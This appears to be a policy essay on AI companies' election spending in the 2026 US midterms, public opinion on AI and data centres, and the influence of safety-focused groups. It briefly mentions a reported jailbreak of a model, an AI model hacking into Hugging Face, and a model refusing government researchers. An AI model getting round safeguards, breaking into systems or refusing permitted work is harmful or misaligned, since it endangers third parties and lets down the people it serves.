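Suppose one network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help and eight who each have an even chance. It can expect 42 winners even if its spending changes no results. Suppose another network backs 17 candidates with even chances and raises each one's chance to 59%. It can expect about ten winners, one or two more than without its spending.

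Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, and many had little record on AI. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to WIRED's count. In July, Public First announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Several Republicans it supported then lost in a year that favored Democrats.

Spending on a safe seat can still be worthwhile, because the dominant party's primary decides who goes to Congress. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future considered its money more effective in primaries, where it could make a candidate known and shape the candidate's approach to AI. Fox News reports that the group spent more than $1 million helping Melissa Bean beat several left-wing opponents in Illinois. But primary records make both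 Leading the Future and Public First look effective. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office counts 25 primary winners among Leading the Future's first 28 candidates, with two still to face voters, and says all of Public First's candidates won except Alex Bores.

Candidates can also lose seats that were considered safe. After three of Leading the Future's candidates won Republican primaries in March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) called their election all but guaranteed. The North Carolina candidate was apparently Laurie Buckhout, who lost in November.

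Press reports give very different totals for this spending, mostly because they count different things. WYSU (2026) cites $43.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs on congressional races by mid-July. Sledge counts $50.7 million spent by the two networks over the whole primary season. UA.News puts Leading the Future's part at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. For the general election, HR NEWS gives $7.4 million and $1.1 million up to 26 October, which together make up the $8.5 million in Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026).

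Leading the Future's spending on the primaries and the general election adds up to about $35 million, $19 million less than its final total. Its non-profit arm's issue advertising (over $5 million) and its advertising in the Florida governor's race (over $2 million) would explain some of the gap, since neither counts as direct spending on federal candidates. Spending in the last week would explain more of it.

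Sledge found that only 5% of all direct spending, including spending on primaries, went to contested general-election races. Of the $7.4 million that Leading the Future had spent on the general election, 31% went to competitive races, a share that mostly reflects a single Senate race in South Carolina.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was not close to being the frontrunner (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Its first advertisement attacked him for wanting to regulate AI at the state level (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

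Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending in support of him at $15 million, while election records cited by HR NEWS put it at $13.2 million. City & State New York (2026) gives a total of about $18 million in support because it includes a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. On 23 June, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led Bores 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

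Leading the Future could claim the result as a victory, but AI groups together spent more for Bores, who lost, than against him. Lasher also had $10 million of help from a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, according to Gothamist. With that money added to the $8 million spent against Bores, each side had about $18 million. Lasher also had endorsements from Bloomberg, Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman. He might have won by the same four points if no AI group had spent anything.

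Others argue that the attacks helped Bores by letting him run as the industry's enemy. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though he had just lost narrowly and had reason to say so. His rise from the middle of a crowded field to a close second is consistent with this argument, but the $15 million of advertising in his favor could explain it equally well. One race can't separate the two explanations, because his supporters' spending was a response to the attacks.

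That response matters most for whether the industry's spending deters other legislators. A state legislator considering an AI bill could learn from Bores's case that the industry will spend $8 million to end her career, but also that its opponents will spend nearly twice as much to save it. Fairshake's threat in 2024 was more frightening because crypto's critics had no comparable fund. Leading the Future also lost some support because of the campaign. Greg Brockman backed out of his second gift after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

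### Other contests

| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R), Senate, South Carolina | Leading the Future and a linked committee: $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Scott Wiener (D), House, California | Public First: $3 million to a committee for him | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (D), House, Colorado | Public First: support, amount unclear | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (D), House primary, North Carolina | Public First: over $1.6 million for | Won |
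| Aaron Flint (R), House, Montana | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for; Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez (D), House, California | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost |
| Byron Donalds (R), governor, Florida | Leading the Future: over $2 million for; Public First: advertisements for | Won |

Graham, a Republican senator, lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future's Republican committee spent just over $2 million supporting her, and the total reaches $4.8 million when a newer committee, Building the Future, is included. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Building the Future began spending in the final weeks, as the seat started to look vulnerable. The money therefore came after her troubles began, and her defeat isn't evidence that it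 caused them. Her defeat does show that several million dollars could not save a candidate from a national swing. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, campaigned on protecting children online, among other issues, so a vote for Andrews wasn't necessarily a vote for rules on frontier models.

Wiener and Rutinel are better evidence about deterrence. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Rutinel helped design Colorado's AI law and made his support for state regulation central to his campaign. Including Bores, three legislators behind major state AI laws ran for Congress, and two won, so writing such a law evidently doesn't have to end a career. But both winners were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats, and nobody knows how they would have done without Public First.

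Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic operatives founded in June, used Fairshake's method against two candidates friendly to the industry, Gomez and Flint. Both lost. Legislators may now fear punishment from either side, which makes it even harder to attribute a legislator's silence to pressure from one side.

Helping a candidate win does not always advance a donor's policy goals, as Donalds shows. Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting him, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulation, which its funders oppose. Public First also advertised for him, because of his apparent opposition to federal preemption, so both networks could count his victory as a success. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, also says he wants "federal guardrails". By contrast, Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support,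 talks about preserving American innovation and competitiveness, much as Leading the Future does.

The donors may still benefit from their spending after the new Congress meets. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that it was "absolutely going to pay off" then. NDTV Profit points out that access to a few lawmakers can be enough to block or dilute a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A senator who owes the network a favour could return it in committee negotiations, without a recorded vote.

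### Advertising, framing and users

Under Premise 4, revenue also buys influence over public opinion. Developers could try to move opinion by advertising, by changing what people think an AI policy is about, or by turning their own users into a political constituency.

Much of the candidate advertising did not try to change opinions about AI. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned only technology investment and competition with China. The network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, ran more direct issue advertising. It bought at least $2.5 million of television time in Ohio in September and October, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. One advertisement credited data centres with over 95,000 jobs in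 Ohio and asked viewers to think of electricians and engineers instead of servers.

The advertisements also framed the issue by presenting unpopular data centres as a source of jobs. They had no visible success. Sherrod Brown, who lost his Senate seat in 2024, won an Ohio seat after attacking tax breaks for data centres, and voters approved measures that included an outright ban on building them in Ohio. Opinion might have been even worse without the advertisements, but only an experiment that showed them in some randomly chosen areas and not others could settle that.

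The appeal to beat China did little better. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology and telecoms companies, told Miller and colleagues that it "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". One poll suggests that the public accepts part of it. In April, Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts in six areas (*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). American competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more voters chose "helps" (38%) than "hurts" (32%).

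Campaign professionals seem to think that criticising data centres works better with voters than praising them. President Trump praised data centres all year, yet a committee tied to his super PAC sent a mailer accusing a North Carolina Democrat of being open to them, according to Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers*.

The ride-hailing company Uber is the usual example of a company mobilizing its users politically. In 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting its growth, Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed riders the long waits it predicted under the limit and urged them to complain to the city. The city shelved the proposal within days, though it adopted a limit in 2018. AI developers have far more users than Uber had, but the reporting on the 2026 campaign describes paid advertising and no similar appeal to chatbot users.

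Such an appeal might not work, because many people use AI without liking it. In a March 2026 NBC News poll of registered voters, 56% had used AI in the past two months and only 26% felt positive about it, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). So at least 30% of those voters, more than half of the users, had used AI recently without feeling positive about it.

People also view AI's effect on their own lives more favorably than its effect on society. In November 2025, half of voters called AI a good thing in their daily lives but only 37% called it good for society, according to Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 57% said it was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

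Uber's riders could see that a limit on cars would make them wait, but a law requiring a developer to publish safety protocols takes nothing away from ChatGPT users. Developers have a better case on data centres, because a shortage of computing power could eventually slow their products down or raise prices. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that even this argument failed with some people in focus groups (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). When they heard that data centres power services such as Netflix, they replied that those services already worked well and asked why anyone needed more buildings.

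### What the polls asked

Pollsters have asked about AI in so many ways that their results are rarely comparable over time, but Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that the share of voters expecting AI to change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years rose from 43% in 2023 to 53% in March 2026. The question measures how important people expect AI to be, and both enthusiasts and pessimists could answer "a lot".

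| Date and pollster | Question or statement | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% agree | Gold |
| November 2025, Fox News | Is AI good or bad for society in general? | 37% good | Fox News |
| November 2025, Edelman | Confident about AI | 32% | Weigel |
| March 2026, NBC News | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes, 34% the opposite | Newsmax |
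| April 2026, Fox News | Opinion of AI | 43% favourable, 54% unfavourable | Fox News |
| October 2026, ABC, Post and Ipsos | Is AI good or bad for society? | 42% good, 57% bad | The Pulse of NH |
| November 2026, NBC News exit poll | Will AI harm society more than it helps? | Two-thirds say harm | NDTV Profit |

Most rows in the table paraphrase the poll question, since news reports seldom print a full questionnaire. The share answering "good" to the two questions about society rose from 37% to 42% between November 2025 and October 2026. That alone would suggest that AI became more popular, but the two NBC polls would suggest the reverse. The NBC polls asked different questions of different groups, registered voters in March and actual voters in November, and the Fox and ABC polls probably offered different answer choices.

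The polls consistently showed that more Americans were negative than positive about AI throughout 2026, and the Gallup result suggests that a large majority wanted rules before the campaign began. However, Gallup's question mentioned slower development as the only downside of those rules, and people might have answered differently if it had mentioned jobs or China.

### How much voters cared

A voter's opinion is the side she takes on an issue, and the issue's salience is how much it affects her vote. Politicians can safely ignore a popular opinion if the issue has no salience.

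Estimates of AI's importance to voters in November range from 1% to 56%. Buchanan said that when his firm asked people what drove their vote, AI was the least chosen answer, at 1%. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of respondents in the NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor.

The two questions measure different things. Buchanan's respondents apparently had to choose from a list, so only those who put AI ahead of issues such as the cost of living would have picked it. The exit poll let voters rate each issue separately, so they could call many issues major factors. Roughly nine in ten also called government corruption a major factor, according to CBS News. AI was not among the six choices on the exit poll's own list of the country's most important problems. Adevărul's *Doi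 din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* reports that 39% picked the economy and 33% the state of democracy. AI was therefore a secondary issue for many voters, and very few treated it as the deciding one.

Democrats nonetheless presented their victory partly as a rejection of the AI industry. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, offers some support for this. In their August poll of 1,000 adults, people who opposed local data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%. Most of that margin could exist because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, but the researchers still found an association after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The association doesn't show which came first, since some people may have turned against data centres because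 candidates they already liked opposed them.

Other causes could easily have produced the Democratic victory on their own. In the exit poll, 63% of voters disapproved of Trump's performance, 44% said they were voting partly to oppose him, and 75% thought the economy was in poor shape. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area too, but voted mostly for Republican candidates.

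Party loyalty mattered much less where voters could decide on data centres directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped to build them. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in a Newsweek webinar a week after the election that Democrats and Republicans differed little in these areas. Politicians had noticed the opposition before election day. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but he still lost the election.

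Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the AI industry's money. His prediction is consistent with a Data for Progress poll of over 3,000 likely voters, in which about three-quarters said that support from AI super PACs would make them less likely to back a candidate. But these voters may not know who paid for an advertisement, and they are angriest about data centres near their homes. A legislator could satisfy many of them by restricting data centres while keeping the rules on frontier models as light as developers want.

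### What turned people against AI

Data centres gave the discontent a visible target. In a survey reported in Talking Points Memo, 28% of opponents cited the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Most of these objections could apply to any large, noisy factory that uses a lot of water, so they probably explain the ballot measures better than they explain why two-thirds of respondents expect AI to harm society. The CBS exit poll did find that people who expect harm from AI also tend to oppose data centres, but either view could lead to the other.

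Many voters were worried about jobs before most of the campaign took place. In November 2025, 58% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, and 10% expected the opposite. Only about three in ten employed voters were very or extremely concerned about their own jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the Newsweek webinar that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control and weren't angry about any one effect of AI.

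The trend began before the hacking incidents of 2026. In March, four months before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, 57% of voters already thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. The incidents may have changed what people fear. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger in the survey, compared with 65% for AI eliminating many jobs and 33% for human extinction. Without an earlier poll that asked about hacking, nobody can tell how much of that concern was new.

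The campaigns probably did more to draw voters' attention to AI than to change their opinions about it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that industry groups made AI a more visible issue by spending so much on it. That was a poor result for Leading the Future, whose donors would gain most if voters paid little attention to AI rules.

Developers may have influenced public opinion most through their own warnings, which cost them nothing to broadcast. Persily and Mamo think AI executives' public statements about job losses and other dangers made people more anxious. If they are right, developers can move public opinion, but some have moved it toward the regulation that, according to premise 4, they would resist.

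## How much influence safety-focused groups have

Premise 5, that safety-focused actors have less money and so less influence over AI, covers several kinds of actor. Developers such as Anthropic train frontier models. Charities, which get most of their money from a few rich donors, pay for research and advise legislators. Independent researchers and evaluators test companies' models, and employees can pressure their company from inside.

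People can influence the law without influencing what companies build, and vice versa. For example, a charity may help write an incident-reporting law that doesn't change any model, and an engineer can change a model by persuading her employer to delay its release, without affecting the law.

### What safety organisations can spend

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, is among the richest in the field, with about $666 million in 2021 after a large gift of cryptocurrency. That is more than four times what Leading the Future said it had raised by April 2026. Anthropic takes in the same amount in less than four days at its third-quarter rate.

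Most safety budgets are much smaller than what frontier developers spend on computing and infrastructure. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical research on AI safety. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, which comes to about $9 billion, or nearly $50 million a day. A developer that put 1% of such a budget into safety research would spend about $90 million in six months.

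Charities also can't use their money as freely as companies. American charities whose donors get a tax deduction may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates, so the Future of Life Institute could not simply have outspent Leading the Future. The two sides were closer to equal in elections. Public First raised its money separately and says it spent more than Leading the Future.

Independent evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before release. The outside testers could do this because Anthropic gave them access to the model.

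### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has dealt with the funding gap between safety-focused groups and AI companies by becoming a well-funded AI company itself. It argues that officials listen to those who build leading models, that rivals copy good practices once a competitor has shown they work, and that researchers need the strongest models to study the dangers those models create.

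Critics reply that another strong competitor speeds up the race, and that staying at the front makes a company dependent on revenue. Anthropic's contracts support the second point. It has $450 billion of non-cancellable cloud agreements over seven to ten years, or $45–64 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was about $67 billion at an annual rate. A company with such bills can delay one model by six weeks, but it could hardly afford to stop for a year. Quartz reports that Amodei himself has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", and reads his essay partly as an attempt to position the company.

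The best-documented case of copying is the safety policy that ties safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, with help from the small non-profit now called METR. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. SB 53 later required large developers in California to publish such a policy. Anthropic's example probably contributed to the spread of these policies, though the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

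Looser rules may spread in the same way. OpenAI added its clause about less careful rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic removed its pledge to pause ten months later. This could happen without one company copying the other, because if a developer's strict rule puts pressure on its competitors, a lenient rule should relieve some of that pressure.

Restricted release is a more recent example. In April 2026 Anthropic began sharing its Mythos model with selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, and in November OpenAI sold GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. OpenAI could have come up with this on its own, since both companies had models that were too dangerous to sell to everyone and too valuable to keep unused. Rivals seem most willing to adopt practices that cost little or give them something to sell, and Anthropic's limits on military use cost much more.

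### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but in July 2025 the Pentagon still awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

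That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The limits existed only in the contract, since the company could not see how the military used Claude or switch it off.

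On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to a news article in the court record.

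Anthropic's record lobbying in early 2026 did not prevent the ban, and some of it was probably a response to the dispute. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei blamed the company's treatment on its failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up its limits. This is one side's account, but if he was right, a larger lobbying budget would not have solved the problem.

Money did make it easier for Anthropic to refuse. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.5% of the company's revenue at its first-quarter rate. The ban on contractors threatened much more. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits and wait, but a small developer might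 have had to give in.

The lawsuits have had opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that a Pentagon official had written to Amodei "I think we are very close here" on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation. But Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of the second in Washington. An appeals court there upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

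Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court read the second law as covering a supplier that could manipulate its software, even without malicious intent. The court also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The California court had considered what appears to be the same incident and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration urged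 the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Even a complete victory in court would not give Anthropic a say in how the military uses AI. Judge Rita Lin (2026) made clear in an earlier order that the Pentagon could switch to other suppliers. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the supplier of an essential system should not keep control over lawful military uses. One can accept that argument and still reject the government's punishment of Anthropic. By refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic kept Claude out of uses it considered unsafe, but left decisions about those uses to the Pentagon and to companies that had accepted the terms.

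Current employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges. So did trade associations including TechNet and CCIA, which had opposed Connecticut's AI law that same month. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) later criticised the appeals court's decision for creating uncertainty for contractors in general. These associations were defending companies against the government, which is a different cause from AI safety.

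Anthropic regained some access in April because it had built a product that was hard to replace, which seems to have helped it more than its record lobbying budget did. After the company announced its Mythos model, Amodei held talks with senior White House officials that Anthropic called "productive and constructive", and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model. The government still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk at the time.

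### The order against Fable 5

The improvement did not last. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department, under export control law. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

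Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific reasons. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. This account comes from the company that lost its product, although it also conceded that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, which does little to help its case.

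On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique and promised the government early access to future models (The Decoder).

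The episode mainly shows how little Anthropic's wealth protected it, though its resources may have helped it settle so quickly. Its revenue that quarter was about 2.4 times the previous quarter's, but officials still took its best models off the market in an evening. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts, but officials used that power without such a process.

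The order also suggests how outsiders can affect what companies release. Anthropic believes that a single technical report, which Anthropic (2026) calls "the Amazon report", led to the order. Amazon is not a small safety group, but an independent evaluator could produce similar evidence for far less than a campaign costs. The evidence had its effect because it reached officials who could act on it immediately. It might have had the same effect even if the danger was as minor as Anthropic says, so this kind of influence can lead to bad decisions as well as good ones.

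### Charities and the writing of laws

Small organisations have had more success with legislation than one would expect from their budgets. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety (a research charity) and Encode (a youth-led non-profit). Encode also co-sponsored SB 53. Developers had much more money, but in both campaigns they were responding to a text that others had proposed.

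The Future of Life Institute pressed the European Union to include general-purpose models in the AI Act, and the final version covers them. ChatGPT's success may well have led to this result even without the charity's efforts, but the case at least shows that the richer side does not always win.

Expertise also brings access, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to the Senate alongside Amodei in July 2023, and that October Majority Leader Chuck Schumer invited the Future of Life Institute to advise a group of senators. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI, so the invitation has brought access but not results, much as Kalla and Broockman found for donors.

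Safety-focused developers can also support such bills, and other developers can back competing ones. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic was backing an Illinois bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. OpenAI was backing another, under which developers would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Legislators can cite Anthropic's endorsement to answer the claim that no developer could operate under the rules, which they could not do with a charity's endorsement.

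### OpenAI's subpoenas

Charities that get involved in legislation can face costly legal demands. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode then had three full-time staff and was campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI also sent subpoenas to several other non-profits that had criticised it.

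OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its court battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

Asking about funding was reasonable in principle, since Musk has paid for safety work before, including a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. But messages to legislators about a bill would reveal little about who paid for a court brief. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena takes a much larger share of a three-person group's time than of OpenAI's. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed weeks later. They could still discourage other small groups from taking on a developer, though nobody can count how many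 stay out as a result.

### Employees and open letters

AI companies depend on a small number of specialists who could easily find other work, so their employees should have unusual power. OpenAI's staff used it in November 2023, after the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman for not being consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board's job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, and many of the employees who opposed it had a financial stake in the company, so employees' influence does not always favour caution.

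Their later protests over Greg Brockman's political donations may have changed how he spent his own money, but not how the company trained its models.

Open letters have attracted much more support than compliance. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading developers paused. Musk signed the letter while setting up xAI, and predicted that the leading developers would ignore it. By September 2026, more than a million people had signed a later declaration calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is proven safe.

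In July 2026, AI employees published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published that September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

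Altman's promise is more than an endorsement because outsiders can check whether OpenAI admits the evaluators, whereas Musk's agreement did not commit xAI to anything. Evaluators inside a company can inform the public, but they may still have no power to stop a release. Agreement on the pace of development would require much more. Anthropic later delayed its next model, but that decision applied only to its own work.

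### Where premise 5 holds

Charities and independent evaluators have little influence over what companies build. They cannot train frontier models, and a developer can ignore their advice or refuse them access unless a government steps in. Their lack of money matters much less when legislatures write laws. In California, small groups helped put strict bills on the agenda, and developers then used their own influence to weaken the bills' terms. A poorly funded group may therefore have a large effect on whether a law exists but much less effect on how strict it is.

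Anthropic is safety-focused but has as much money as its rivals. It decides what its own models can do and how fast it develops them, which is control that a safety charity could not buy with its entire endowment. It has much less control over other developers, who have copied its less demanding practices and taken business that it refused. Its wealth also gave it little influence over an administration that disagreed with it.

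Building AI gives a group more direct influence over the technology than shaping the law does, but it takes an enormous amount of money. Laws can bind every developer at once, but they come slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In California, 19 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, and developers released several generations of models in that time.
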